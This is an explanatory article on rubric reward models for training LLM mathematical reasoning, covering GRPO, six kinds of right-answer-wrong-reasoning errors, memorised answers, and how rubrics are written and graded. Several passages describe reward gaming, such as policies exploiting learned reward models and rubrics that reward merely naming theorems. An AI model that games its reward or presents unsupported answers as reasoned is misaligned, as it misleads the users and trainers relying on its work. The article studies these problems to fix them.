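# Rubric reward models for reasoning: grading whole solutions and calibrating the scores

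## Why grade the whole solution and not only the answer

A rubric reward model (RRM) is a language model that grades worked solutions. It receives a problem, a complete solution and a rubric, which is a list of criteria and their points written for that problem. It writes an analysis of the solution and then gives a score, which developers use as a reward when they train another model to reason. Most of the research concerns mathematics, where problems usually have a known answer and experts can check whether an argument holds.

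Reasoning models are language models that write out their working before they answer. Their usual training mostly rewards a correct final answer, regardless of the working. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, found that a model trained this way often reached correct answers through invalid arguments, and they proposed the rubric reward model (RRM) as a remedy. Their preprint dates from October 2025. The Association for Computational Linguistics published a revised version in July 2026, with a different author order, as Yuan, Mang and colleagues (2026), *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*.

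### How rewards train a reasoning model

In reinforcement learning, a system makes attempts, receives a numerical score for each, and changes so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. Here the system is a language model, called the policy. It writes a solution one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each with some randomness, so repeated attempts at the same problem differ. Each complete solution sampled from the policy is a rollout, and its score is the reward.

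A reward means little without a comparison. A correct answer to an easy problem is nothing special, while a correct answer to a problem the policy usually fails is worth reinforcing. Training algorithms therefore work with the advantage, which measures how much better a rollout did than expected. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the older standard method, trains a second network to predict the expected reward and limits how far the policy can move in one update. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced as a variant of PPO, drops the second network. It samples a group of rollouts for the same problem and compares them with each other:

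A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Here r is the reward of one rollout, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over the rewards in its group. Suppose the policy writes eight solutions and two end in the right answer, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each solution with a right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each of the others gets −0.58. If all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the policy learns nothing from the group.

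The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that GRPO assigns the same advantage to every token in a rollout, so an absurd line in a solution with a right answer is reinforced as much as a good one. Dividing by the standard deviation also enlarges the advantage when nearly all rollouts in a group earn the same reward. If only one of the eight solutions is right, its advantage rises to +2.65. A lone right answer to a hard problem is therefore reinforced most strongly, even though luck is a likely explanation for it.

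### What the reward can depend on

An outcome reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a well-known example. The model had to put its final answer in a specified place, such as a box, where a fixed rule could compare it with the known answer. A further reward enforced the required format. DeepSeek, the company that trained the model, kept learned reward models out of this training because it had observed that policies exploit them in large runs. The same concern applies to rubric graders, and it is a serious argument for outcome rewards. Comparing two numbers with a fixed rule also takes little compute, and a policy can't easily pass off a wrong number as correct.

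Checking only the final answer also gives no information about the rest of the solution. Later in 2025, *DeepSeekMath-V2*, by another DeepSeek team (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), called the final answer an unreliable proxy for correct reasoning. The paper added that checking answers is useless for theorem proving, where there may be no final answer to compare.

A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a solution, usually without a rubric for the problem. This gives denser feedback, since a mistake in line three can lower the reward at line three. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) lists more faithful stepwise reasoning among the benefits, and unstable training and needlessly long solutions among the risks. Scoring steps can also miss flaws that aren't in any particular step. If a problem asks for all solutions and the model finds one by trial, every line may be true, but the argument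 that no others exist is missing. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about shortcuts. A model may check each candidate answer correctly, so a search for false steps finds nothing, even though the overall strategy bypasses the reasoning the problem was meant to test.

The RRM checks the whole solution against the rubric, writes its analysis and then gives an integer score from 0 to 10, which Mang and colleagues rescale to a reward between 0 and 1. Because a language model generates each token from the text before it, a score written after the analysis can depend on the flaws listed there. A person can also read the analysis to see why a solution lost points. The rubric adds criteria specific to the problem, such as showing that no other solution exists. Shao, Luo and colleagues built a similar verifier that also writes its analysis first, but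 it applies one general rubric to every proof and has only three scores: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound one with minor errors or omitted details, and 0 for a fatal flaw.

In the earlier group of eight, one of the two right solutions might be sound and the other a lucky guess. An outcome reward gives both an advantage of +1.73. If a grader instead scores the sound solution 1.0, the guess 0.3 and the other six 0, the advantages become +2.53, +0.41 and −0.49. The guess still has a small positive advantage because its score is above the group's low average. Its advantage would be negative if the six wrong solutions all scored higher than the guess.

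### Do outcome rewards favour sound reasoning anyway?

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu et al., 2025) proves that GRPO with an outcome reward increases p, the expected share of rollouts whose reasoning is sound, under two assumptions. The first is that sound reasoning has a higher probability of ending in the right answer (α) than unsound reasoning does (β). The second is that the group of rollouts is large enough to give stable averages and contains both right and wrong answers.

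The expected reward across the group is then pα + (1 − p)β. A sound rollout earns α on average, so subtracting the group's expected reward and dividing by the standard deviation σ gives sound reasoning an average advantage of (1 − p)(α − β)/σ, which is positive. The same steps give unsound reasoning an average advantage of −p(α − β)/σ, which is negative. Training therefore pushes the model toward sound reasoning.

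Wen and colleagues supported this with measurements. They compared Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B model with a version trained with outcome rewards, and counted a problem as solved only when the answer was correct and an automatic judge accepted the reasoning. The trained version solved more problems at every number of attempts they tested, up to 1,024.

The theorem is about averages, though, which can hide rewards for unsound reasoning. Take a hard problem with p = 0.1, α = 0.9 and β = 0.2. Sound rollouts get +1.42 on average and unsound ones −0.16, consistent with the theorem. But two thirds of the right answers come from unsound reasoning, and each of those gets +1.64, the same as a right answer with a sound argument behind it. Unsound reasoning is penalized only when it leads to a wrong answer. Its average penalty also shrinks as p falls, and if the policy never reasons soundly about a problem,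 training has no sound rollouts to reinforce.

*The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) looked only at rollouts with right answers and used GPT-5-mini to score their reasoning. The reasoning was better on problems that the policy had found easy at the start. On problems the policy failed to learn, the reasoning in these rewarded rollouts stayed poor throughout training. *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) found that during outcome-only training on multimodal problems, which combine text with images, the rate at which reasoning and answer disagreed rose from 6% at step 60 to 19% at step 140.

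All of this is consistent with the theorem, because an outcome reward can improve reasoning overall and still give full credit to bad arguments that reach the correct answer, especially where good arguments are rare.

### Six kinds of false positive

A solution with a correct final answer and unsound reasoning is a false positive. To find out what such solutions look like, Mang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, with an outcome reward and collected four solutions to each of 170 problems: 30 from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), 40 from the 2023 American Mathematics Competitions, and 50 each from the test sets MATH500 and OlympiadBench. Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro compared the 680 solutions with reference solutions and drafted a list of error types. Four PhD students then judged the solutions, discarding a handful of problems that needed a missing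 diagram or went beyond their expertise. They sorted the false positives and described any that did not fit the draft, and the final list had six types.

| Kind | What goes wrong | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inductive overgeneralisation | The model infers a general rule from a few cases | It tests n = 1, 2 and 3, sees that n² + n is even, and concludes that this holds for all n | 21 |
| Outcome irrelevance | An error does not affect the quantity asked for | It finds x = −5 instead of 5, but the question asks for the absolute value of x | 15 |
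| Neglected operational preconditions | The model uses an operation without checking that it is allowed | It divides by x without ruling out x = 0; the solution happens to be x = 2 | 34 |
| Unverified assumptions | An unproved assumption happens to fit the case | It assumes that a triangle is equilateral, and the largest triangle indeed is | 18 |
| Numerical coincidence | An invalid method gives the right number | It cancels the 6s in 16/64 and gets 1/4 | 22 |
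| Miracle steps | The right result appears with nothing to justify it | After some confused working it suddenly writes x = 1003 | 21 |

The counts add up to 131. In a separate comparison of human and automatic judgements, annotators reviewed 403 right-answer solutions from the same model and classed 152 of them (38%) as false positives.

Some of these flaws are much more serious than others. The most common kind, neglected preconditions, is often a single missing line, for which a teacher might take off a mark. A numerical coincidence or a miracle step, however, leaves the answer with no support. This is one reason to give solutions a graded score instead of only marking them sound or unsound.

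In one published case, an outcome-trained model reached the right answer by coincidence. A process P reflects a point in the x-axis, moves it up by 2 units and reflects it in the y-axis. After six applications of P the point is at (−7, −1), and the problem asks where it started. The model undid one reflection or shift at a time and counted each as a full application of P, so it undid P only twice. But P sends (x, y) to (−x, 2 − y), and applying it twice returns a point to where it was. Undoing P twice therefore gives the same result as undoing it six times, and the model's answer of (−7, −1) was correct. The same method would generally fail for a process that did not repeat in this way.

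A model trained with rubric rewards noticed the repetition, proved it and used it. Its solution also contains an error, but the error is in a final check that the argument did not need, and the answer is still correct. Counting both solutions only as false positives hides the difference between them.

A single solution can also combine several flaws. Mang and colleagues open with one about a functional equation, a problem in which the unknowns are functions. Its answer, f(n) = n and g(n) = 1, is also the answer to problem A4 on the 2011 shortlist for the International Mathematical Olympiad. That problem asks for all pairs of functions on the positive integers that satisfy

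g^(f(n))(n) + f^(g(n)+1)(n) = 1 + f(n+1) − g(n+1)

The superscripts denote repeated application, so f²(n) means f(f(n)). The model's solution begins with two failed attempts. In Step 4, the model writes down the correct pair without deriving it, which is the miracle step. It checks the pair only at n = 1 and presents it as the solution for all n, which is inductive overgeneralisation. In Step 5, it computes f²(n) as n². Since f(n) = n, the correct value is n, but this error does not affect the final answer.

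Testing only n = 1 hides the model's wrong formula for f², because 1² = 1. At n = 2, both sides of the shortlist equation equal 3, but the model's formula would give 5 on the left, so one more test would have led the model to reject the correct answer. An outcome reward gives the solution full marks, even though the solution also doesn't show that no other pair works, which is the hard part of a problem like this.

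### Miracle steps and remembered answers

In a miracle step, the correct result must come from somewhere other than the written working. Mang and colleagues suspected memory. Perhaps the problem and its answer were in the model's training data, and the model could retrieve the answer but not reconstruct an argument for it.

They tested this by making the model give its final answer immediately, without reasoning. Beam search, which follows many of the most probable continuations in parallel, produced a ranked list of candidate answers. Across the four benchmarks, the correct answer was among the top 64 candidates for between 33% and 73% of the samples. The figure was 83% for problems that had produced miracle steps and 63% for problems with other kinds of false positive.

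The model very probably had memorised answers to draw on. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a related model of the previous generation, the first 60% of the text of each problem in MATH-500. It reproduced the remaining text word for word for 54.6% of the problems and answered 53.6% of the problems correctly. The figures for Llama3.1-8B, a model of similar size from Meta, were 3.8% and 2.4%. On newly released problems, the Qwen model's figures fell to 0% and 2%, which is hard to explain unless it had already seen MATH-500.

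Two later studies extend this to Qwen3 models. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found the same pattern in Qwen3-8B. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) measured a contamination score of 45.9% on the MATH benchmark for Qwen3-4B, compared with about 14.8% for Pythia-1.4B.

The model had seen the problems, but this does not show that it used them in its miracle steps, since there are other ways to reach an answer without working. Some answers are easy to guess. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a list of 64 different random guesses would include the right one 6.4% of the time, and sensible guesses would do better. An easy problem might also need no written working. The model could also reach the answer without reasoning on 63% of the problems with other false positives, yet those solutions went wrong in ways other than miracle steps.

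A model may also compute an answer internally without writing the computation down. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) cut a model's reasoning short at successive points, made it answer immediately, and measured how much the probability of its answer changed. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with outcome rewards on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of program-generated puzzles. On 18 of the tasks the measure ended below 0.1 (zero means the written reasoning has no effect), and they concluded that the model had in effect settled on its answer before it began to write. The model is unlikely to have memorized answers to freshly generated puzzles, so an answer can be independent of the written steps even when it isn't remembered.

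The size of the gap between 83% and 63% is also uncertain. If it was computed from the 21 miracle-step cases and the 110 others in the table, the difference is about two standard errors, and it is even less certain if several of the solutions are to the same problem.

Mang and colleagues call the link correlational and name simple problems, guessable answers and rough approximation as possible contributors. Yuan and colleagues linked miracle steps to memorisation alone in their preprint's abstract, but the abstract they published in 2026 links them to "answer-recall shortcuts, including memorization from pretraining". The broader wording seems about right, because the probe shows that the answers were unusually easy to reach without working, and memory is a likely reason for many of them. A sharper test would repeat the probe on problems written after the model's training data ended. If miracle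 steps became rare there, memory would be the main cause.

The origin of an unsupported answer matters less for reward design, because an outcome reward credits the answer either way. A rubric can require an explicit link between steps, and in experiments by Mang and colleagues, training on rubric scores reduced miracle steps by 71%.

### How often leading models do this

The problem also occurs in leading models, not only in a small one with four billion parameters. Mang and colleagues tested four leading models, in the versions available in September 2025, on 32 problems. They chose problems that their own outcome-trained model had answered correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but never with sound reasoning. Each leading model wrote one solution per problem, and human annotators judged the results. GPT-5-thinking produced 4 false positives among 29 solutions (14%), Gemini-2.5-Pro 8 among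 27 (30%), Claude-4-Sonnet-thinking 11 among 26 (42%) and o4-mini 12 among 25 (48%).

These results show that models much stronger than Qwen3-4B also reached right answers by bad routes, but they don't measure how often this happens on ordinary problems, because the problems were selected for being easy to get right that way. Even for problems of this kind, 4 in 29 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 5% to 30%. The annotators noted that o4-mini tended to shorten or cut off its reasoning, which made its solutions hard to assess and may have raised its count. Newer models have since replaced all four.

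One of the 32 problems asks how many pairs of positive real numbers a and b satisfy (1 + 2a)(2 + 2b)(2a + b) = 32ab. The sum of two positive numbers is at least twice the square root of their product, so the three brackets are at least 2√(2a), 4√b and 2√(2ab). These bounds multiply to 32ab, so each bracket must equal its bound. This forces a = 1/2 and b = 1, so the answer is one pair. Claude-4-Sonnet-thinking found this pair by trial, reported that some alternatives had failed, and claimed there were no others. GPT-5-thinking didn't check for a zero denominator while simplifying, and o4-mini made a substitution error. The totals above count all three equally, though Claude's solution lacks the entire argument for uniqueness and GPT-5's omits a check.

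Figures from other studies vary widely, largely because they count different things. The worst results come from Mahdavi and colleagues' 2025 audit of solutions to Olympiad shortlist problems, which *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) summarises. The audit tested models that are now old. When the final answer was right, the full solution was correct in 12.5% of cases for OpenAI's o1, 14.3% for o3-mini, and none for DeepSeek R1 and two other models.

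In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected solutions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to 79 hard physics questions. Of the 154 solutions with a correct answer, 24 (16%) contained an error. They counted a step as an error only if it made a false claim, not if it made a plausible claim without support, so a miracle step that reaches a true statement could pass.

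Ren and colleagues looked for solutions to hard mathematics, physics and chemistry problems that replace the essential derivation with guessing, enumeration or numerical search. Among answers that earned credit, their automatic judge flagged such shortcuts in 21.0% for GPT-5.5, 21.2% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-4.1, included as a deliberately weak reference, had the highest rate of the eleven models, at 44.1%. Compared with expert labels, the judge missed 39% of the shortcuts and wrongly flagged 17% of the clean solutions.

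Ren and colleagues treat their rates as lower bounds for this reason, but a judge with those two error rates would flag too many solutions whenever fewer than about 30% actually used shortcuts. The trend with difficulty looks more reliable than any single rate. Over all solutions, right or wrong, the judge flagged 2.2% on easy textbook problems, 28.3% on competition problems and 37.4% on questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which is meant to test the limits of what models can do.

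## Writing a rubric for each problem

Researchers first used rubrics as training rewards for tasks such as writing and following complex instructions, where no fixed rule can check the result. Gunjal and colleagues' *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) is a well-known example. According to *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), this method uses a language model to mark each criterion as met or unmet, then combines the marks into one reward for the whole response.

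In mathematics a rule can usually check the answer, so Mang and colleagues wanted rubrics to catch the six kinds of flaw they had found in solutions with right answers. The criteria must be specific enough to expose a missing argument in a particular problem. But whoever writes the rubric doesn't know which method a solution will use, and criteria that follow one method too closely will mark down a sound solution that uses another.

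### Starting from the problem alone

Mang and colleagues had Gemini-2.5-Pro write the rubrics. Their prompt tells the model to act as a competition coach and write a ten-point marking scheme, not a solution. It includes one hand-written example, for a proof that the points A(0, 0), B(4, 0), C(4, 4) and D(0, 4) form a square. The example gives 1 point for stating the goal and the properties the strategy relies on, and 6 points for calculating and verifying those properties. The last 3 points are for naming the definition or theorem that links the properties to the conclusion, stating the conclusion, and leaving no gaps.

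Each criterion has to describe an action that a grader can observe. The prompt bans words such as "accuracy" and "rigor" and suggests phrases like "Correctly writes the distance formula". Graders may disagree about whether a proof is rigorous, but rarely about whether it contains a particular formula.

The prompt also forbids separate criteria for particular methods. A student could use side lengths and an angle, or the diagonals, and earn all six points with any set of properties that is enough to prove the shape is a square. A proof that shows only four equal sides can't earn all six, because a rhombus also has four equal sides. The four points in the problem do form a square, so this is the same kind of failure as a right answer with unsound reasoning.

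Mang and colleagues explain how these requirements correspond to the flaws:

| What the rubric requires | Flaws it targets |
|---|---|
| Explicit checks of conditions and constraints | Neglected operational preconditions, unverified assumptions |
| Conditions that are sufficient for a general proof, not just a few examples | Inductive overgeneralisation |
| An explicit link from each step to the next | Miracle steps |
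| A coherent argument from strategy to conclusion | Numerical coincidence, outcome irrelevance |

The prompt doesn't list the six flaws, though. The rubric for an equation includes a check that x isn't zero only if Gemini predicts that someone will divide by x. The last row is also less direct than the others, because a solution can have a strategy, a calculation and a conclusion and still cancel the 6s in 16/64. The grader has to notice that invalid step without much help from the rubric.

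Gemini wrote each rubric from the problem alone, without a reference solution, so it had to work out what a sound argument needs. If it can't solve the problem, its rubric may require a false intermediate result or leave out the hard part. Mang and colleagues therefore dropped the problems where Gemini's own answer differed from the reference answer. This left about 9,000 of the 10,000 problems they had drawn at random from Polaris, a collection of training problems.

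This filter removes some of the hardest problems. It also checks only final answers, which is the weakness that rubrics are supposed to fix. If Gemini reached the right answer through unsound reasoning, the problem would pass the filter, and its rubric might omit the argument that Gemini missed.

However, the method needs only one call to Gemini per problem, whereas Mang and colleagues estimate that having Gemini score every step directly would take about 200, for ten solutions of twenty steps each. In principle, it is also the most open to unusual solutions. But a correct proof with no stated strategy could still lose a point under a rubric like the one for the square, even though stating the strategy would add nothing to the argument.

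### Starting from a reference solution

When the model writing a rubric has an official solution, the rubric no longer depends on that model's mathematical ability. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) introduces ProofBench, a set of 435 model-written proofs of 145 competition problems, with each proof marked by experts from 0 to 7. Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote the marking schemes here too, but it received reference solutions along with each problem.

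The prompt draws on advice from Evan Chen, who has written marking schemes for the United States Emergent Mathematicians Olympiad (USEMO). Each scheme has three parts:

- **Checkpoints** award points for progress. At least four of the seven points go to the main idea and other critical steps, and at most three to routine work.
- **Zero-credit items** are arguments that look like progress but earn nothing, such as a conjecture without a proof.
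- **Deductions** take off one or two points or cap the total. Only the largest deduction applies, so penalties can't pile up.

The scheme for Problem 2 of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) shows how the parts interact. The problem concerns a polynomial P of degree n with real coefficients, no repeated roots and P(0) ≠ 0. For some positive integer k < n, every real polynomial of degree k that divides P has at least one zero coefficient. The task is to prove that P has a nonreal root.

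The reference solution supposes that all the roots are real and derives a contradiction in four steps:

1. It keeps only k + 1 of the roots, which reduces the problem to the case n = k + 1.
2. Removing one root at a time gives n polynomials of degree n − 1, each with a zero coefficient. The first and last coefficients can't be zero, so there are only n − 2 places for it. Two of the n polynomials must therefore have a zero in the same place, by the pigeonhole principle.
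3. Let x + r₁ and x + r₂ be the factors removed to make those two polynomials, and let Q be what remains of P without either factor. If the shared zero is the coefficient of x^m, and b_m is the coefficient of x^m in Q, then r₁b_m + b_(m−1) = 0 and r₂b_m + b_(m−1) = 0. Subtracting gives (r₁ − r₂)b_m = 0. Since r₁ and r₂ differ, b_m = 0, and then b_(m−1) = 0 as well. So Q has two consecutive zero coefficients.
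4. A lemma shows that such a polynomial can't have only distinct real roots. Differentiating it enough times moves the two zeros to the end, which makes 0 a double root. But by Rolle's theorem, a derivative has a root between any two roots of the original polynomial, so if all the roots are real and distinct, the same is true of every derivative's roots.

Suppose a solution gets the first three steps right and has the right idea for the lemma, but supports it with a false claim, for example that a polynomial and its derivatives have the same roots. The scheme allows one point for a partial proof of the lemma, so the solution might earn:

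| Checkpoint | Available | Earned |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction to n = k + 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two polynomials share a zero position | 2 | 2 |
| Q has two consecutive zero coefficients | 2 | 2 |
| Proof of the lemma | 2 | 1 |
| **Total** | **7** | **6** |

The scheme also caps the total at 5 if the lemma is flawed, so the solution scores 5. If the solution had also omitted that r₁ and r₂ differ, it would normally lose a point for a minor gap, but only one deduction applies, so the score would still be 5.

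The cap therefore cancels the partial point for the lemma when the rest of the proof is complete. A weaker solution that earned 1 + 2 + 0 + 1 = 4 would keep that point, since 4 is below the cap. The scheme's other two caps limit a proof to 6 if it doesn't justify the reduction and to 3 if it stops after the pigeonhole step. A grader who applies the checkpoints correctly won't exceed these scores anyway, so these two caps mainly guard against generous marking.

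The score for an unusual method depends on how complete the solution is. The USAMO scheme gives full credit for proving the lemma by either Rolle's theorem or Descartes' rule of signs, because the reference solution includes both. The prompt requires a separate chain of checkpoints for each legitimate approach, and the grader counts only the highest-scoring chain. Ma and colleagues also told their experts to treat the scheme as a reference and not as a rigid checklist, so a complete proof by an unforeseen route can earn all 7 points.

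Partial progress on such a route is harder to reward. The experts noticed this with a 2024 USEMO problem. The official scheme gave partial credit based on how strong a bound the contestant proved, but the model-written schemes gave it for steps in the official solution. A contestant who proved a weaker bound in another way could earn points under the official scheme but none under the model-written ones.

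### Comparing right and wrong attempts

Xie and colleagues took their criteria from several attempts at each problem. GPT-5 wrote the solutions, and a comparison with the known answer divided them into right and wrong ones. GPT-5 then received both groups, along with the correct answer, and wrote a rubric that captured the difference. Each line of the rubric has one of four labels:

- SUGGEST describes a key step that a solution should contain.
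- PITFALL describes a mistake to avoid.
- BONUS describes an especially clever or efficient argument.
- ANSWER states the correct final answer.

The prompt limits the rubric to eight lines, with PITFALL and BONUS items included only when the model is confident about them. Xie and colleagues produced 16,560 rubrics this way and used them for step-wise training.

The main advantage of this approach is that the wrong attempts show which mistakes a model really makes on the problem. In Mang and colleagues' method, Gemini has to generate likely mistakes without seeing real attempts. But Xie and colleagues took the wrong attempts from GPT-5, while the policies they trained were Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters. A smaller model may well make simpler mistakes that don't appear in GPT-5's attempts.

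One of their published rubrics also shows how such criteria can tie a problem to one method. The problem is to find xy + 1/(xy), given x + 1/y = 3 and y + 1/x = 4. The three SUGGEST items are to multiply the two equations to get 12, expand the product to xy + 2 + 1/(xy), and subtract 2 to get 10. The PITFALL item is losing the 2 in the expansion. The BONUS item rewards finding the answer without solving for x and y individually, which any solution that follows the SUGGEST items already does.

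A student could also solve for x and y. Multiplying the first equation by y and the second by x shows that 3y and 4x both equal xy + 1, so y = 4x/3. Substituting this gives a quadratic equation for x, and then xy is either 5 + 2√6 or 5 − 2√6. Each is the reciprocal of the other, so the sum is 10 in both cases. This solution is longer but valid, and it contains none of the three suggested steps. A grader that applied the rubric literally would give it credit only for the answer, the same as for a guess of 10.

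Some evidence suggests that this matters beyond one example. Xie and colleagues checked 100 solutions sampled during training. Those with a right answer satisfied 74.2% of the SUGGEST items and the others 24.7%, so the items do separate good work from bad. But solutions with right answers still lacked about a quarter of the suggested steps. Some of them probably skipped necessary work and others may have used a different method, but the figures don't distinguish between the two.

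Xie and colleagues acknowledge that their rubrics may favour the ways GPT-5 tends to reason, particularly when few of the sampled solutions take a different approach. They suggest having several models write the rubrics and people check them.

### Keeping the steps that recur

*AutoRubric* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) built each rubric only from steps that solutions with right answers had in common. The problems combine text with images. For each one, a lightly trained version of the policy, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, wrote eight solutions. If more than three had the right answer, a larger text-only model, gpt-oss-120b, compared those solutions and listed the steps they shared. The rubric leaves out steps that appear in only a few solutions, on the assumption that they are mistaken or unnecessary. A solution's rubric reward is the fraction of the listed steps that it contains.

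One problem shows a folding door made of rhombuses with sides of 0.4 units and asks how many fit across a width of 8. In the intended arrangement, each rhombus is as wide as its side is long, so the answer is 8/0.4 = 20. One solution does this division and stops. Another gets 20, halves it to 10, adds 1 to get 11, and then gives 20 as its final answer. A rubric built from the steps the two solutions share would keep only the division, which is the sound part.

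This works if sound solutions resemble each other and unsound ones go wrong in different ways. It can fail if the policy often takes the same shortcut. If most of the solutions with right answers made the same unjustified assumption, that assumption could become a criterion.

The method also can't cover problems that the policy rarely solves. Jia and colleagues obtained rubrics for 26,144 of their 38,870 training problems (67%). The rest had only an outcome reward, and they were mostly the harder problems, where a right answer is most likely to come from a bad argument.

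This approach penalizes unusual methods more than the other three do. If a valid method appears in only one of the eight attempts, the comparison treats its distinctive steps as noise. A later solution that uses that method can then earn points only for what it shares with the usual method.

### How good the rubrics are

While developing their prompt, Ma and colleagues had two experts rate marking schemes from 0 (completely wrong) to 3 (as good as an expert's). In one round, both experts gave 35 of 36 schemes at least a 2 (mostly correct, with details to improve). The schemes in the final dataset were written with official solutions available, but experts judged only about 85% of them to be reasonable and of high quality.

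The experts' most serious complaint was that many schemes gave partial credit for merely stating a lemma, definition or formula. This would be especially harmful in training, because a policy could earn points by listing relevant theorems without using them. The USAMO scheme avoids this by including "merely stating theorems" on its zero-credit list. Some schemes also deducted points for small calculation errors, despite an instruction in the prompt not to.

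Showing Gemini examples of real marking schemes didn't fix these flaws. Over 36 problems, one expert preferred the scheme written without examples 13 times and the one written with them 10 times. The other expert's counts were 17 and 8.

The evidence for the other two kinds of rubric is thinner. Human raters gave a sample of 100 AutoRubric rubrics an average of 4.18 out of 5. Xie and colleagues had Gemini-3-Flash check 51,583 rubric items from about 8,000 problems, and the model accepted 98% of the items as correct, relevant and properly labelled. The 1,027 rejected items could be spread across as many as 13% of the rubrics. Two of the researchers also checked 100 items by hand and disagreed with the model on 8% of them, which makes it hard to confirm that only 2% of items are faulty.

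An item can also be correct and relevant without being necessary, like the instruction to multiply the two equations. *Rubrics on Trial* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which unnecessary criteria let a wrong answer outscore a right one. The right answer is Canberra, and the rubric has one criterion for correctness and two for style. If every criterion counts equally, a wrong answer in the preferred style scores 2 out of 3, and a right answer in another style scores 1.

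They propose a test for such criteria. A model writes the best answer it can that breaks the criterion, then edits it just enough to satisfy the criterion. If the edit doesn't improve the answer, the criterion is probably unnecessary. Starting with an answer that meets the criterion and editing it to break the criterion is less reliable, because the edit often removes useful content, which alone makes the answer worse. Yang and colleagues therefore keep a new criterion only if the answer that meets it is better in both comparisons. In the problem about x and y, the test would start with a good solution that finds both numbers without multiplying the equations, and adding that step wouldn't improve it.

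Yang and colleagues also tested whether models can recognise a bad rubric by reading it. They added a plausible but harmful criterion to standard rubrics from three benchmarks and asked two models which version was better. When the models compared the text of the rubrics, they chose correctly 15% to 72% of the time, and less than half the time in five of the six tests. When they compared answers written to fit each rubric, they chose correctly 65% to 91% of the time. These benchmarks mostly test open-ended questions, not mathematical proofs, but the result is a reason to be careful with Gemini-3-Flash's 98%, which also came from reading the items.

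Even imperfect rubrics can be better than none. Jia and colleagues trained one version of their model with a judge that scored the reasoning without a problem-specific rubric. They compared it with two other versions on five benchmarks, counting an answer only if it was correct and agreed with the model's own reasoning. The version with only an outcome reward averaged 47.1%, the version with a judge but no rubrics 49.4%, and the version with rubrics 53.2%. More than half of the total gain therefore came from adding the rubrics.

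### What happens when the rubric changes

A model that writes a rubric for the same problem twice will usually write two different ones. Ma and colleagues measured how much this affects grading by having OpenAI's o3 grade the ProofBench solutions with three sets of marking schemes: the ones the human experts had used, new ones that Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote from the same prompt, and ones that o3 wrote itself. The grader had the reference solutions each time.

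| Marking scheme | Average error (points out of 7) | Within one point of the experts | Rank agreement | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.964 | 76.5% | 0.502 | −0.008 |
| New, by Gemini-2.5-Pro | 1.156 | 70.0% | 0.515 | +0.219 |
| New, by o3 | 1.196 | 70.4% | 0.460 | +0.020 |

Rank agreement here is Kendall's tau, which is 1 when the grader ranks a problem's solutions in the same order as the experts and about 0 when the two orders are unrelated. Bias is the average of the grader's score minus the experts' score.

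The paper labels the original schemes "human", but Gemini-2.5-Pro also wrote those. The first two rows therefore compare two outputs of the same model from the same prompt, and using the new schemes instead of the originals raised the average error by a fifth. This doesn't show that the new schemes were worse, because the experts had marked the solutions with the original schemes in front of them. Any scheme that divided the points differently would match their scores less well, even if it was just as fair.

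The effect on training may also be smaller than the average error suggests. GRPO compares solutions to the same problem, so the advantages don't change if a new rubric adds the same amount to every score. The order of the solutions matters more, and the new Gemini schemes matched the experts' order about as well as the originals did. The o3 schemes did slightly worse, but this measure is rough with only three solutions per problem. A changed rubric is a bigger problem when a score needs a fixed meaning, such as when developers treat every solution above a certain score as sound.

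Both sets of new schemes were still better than no scheme. When o3 had only the reference solution, its average error was 1.330, and it overscored by almost half a point on average.

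## Training a model to grade

A grader has to apply each problem's rubric to every solution the policy writes. Mang and colleagues trained their policy for 200 steps, with a batch size of 512 and eight solutions per problem. That comes to about 100,000 gradings if the batch size counts solutions, or 800,000 if it counts problems. They used a set of scores from Gemini-2.5-Pro, which had written the rubrics, to train a much smaller model to grade in its place.

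### Why a small grader is useful

A large hosted model costs more per solution, although the bill can be modest when answers are short. In an experiment with *Autorubric* (2026), an evaluation framework unrelated to Jia and colleagues' similarly named method, a hosted Gemini model graded 50 training steps for about $12. That is about a tenth of a cent per answer if each step covered 32 prompts with eight answers each. But those answers averaged around 1,000 tokens, and the task was following instructions, which is easier to check than a proof.

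A grader's speed can matter as much as its price. In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model to write Olympiad proofs, and each batch contained 1,024 proofs to grade. Writing, grading and training run at the same time, so a slow grader holds up the rest. They found that OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with medium reasoning effort graded nearly as well as GPT-OSS-120B with high effort, and used the smaller model. The Qwen3 models they tried couldn't reliably apply all the rubrics. Mang and colleagues' grader is a small Qwen3 model, so it probably needed the extra training described below.

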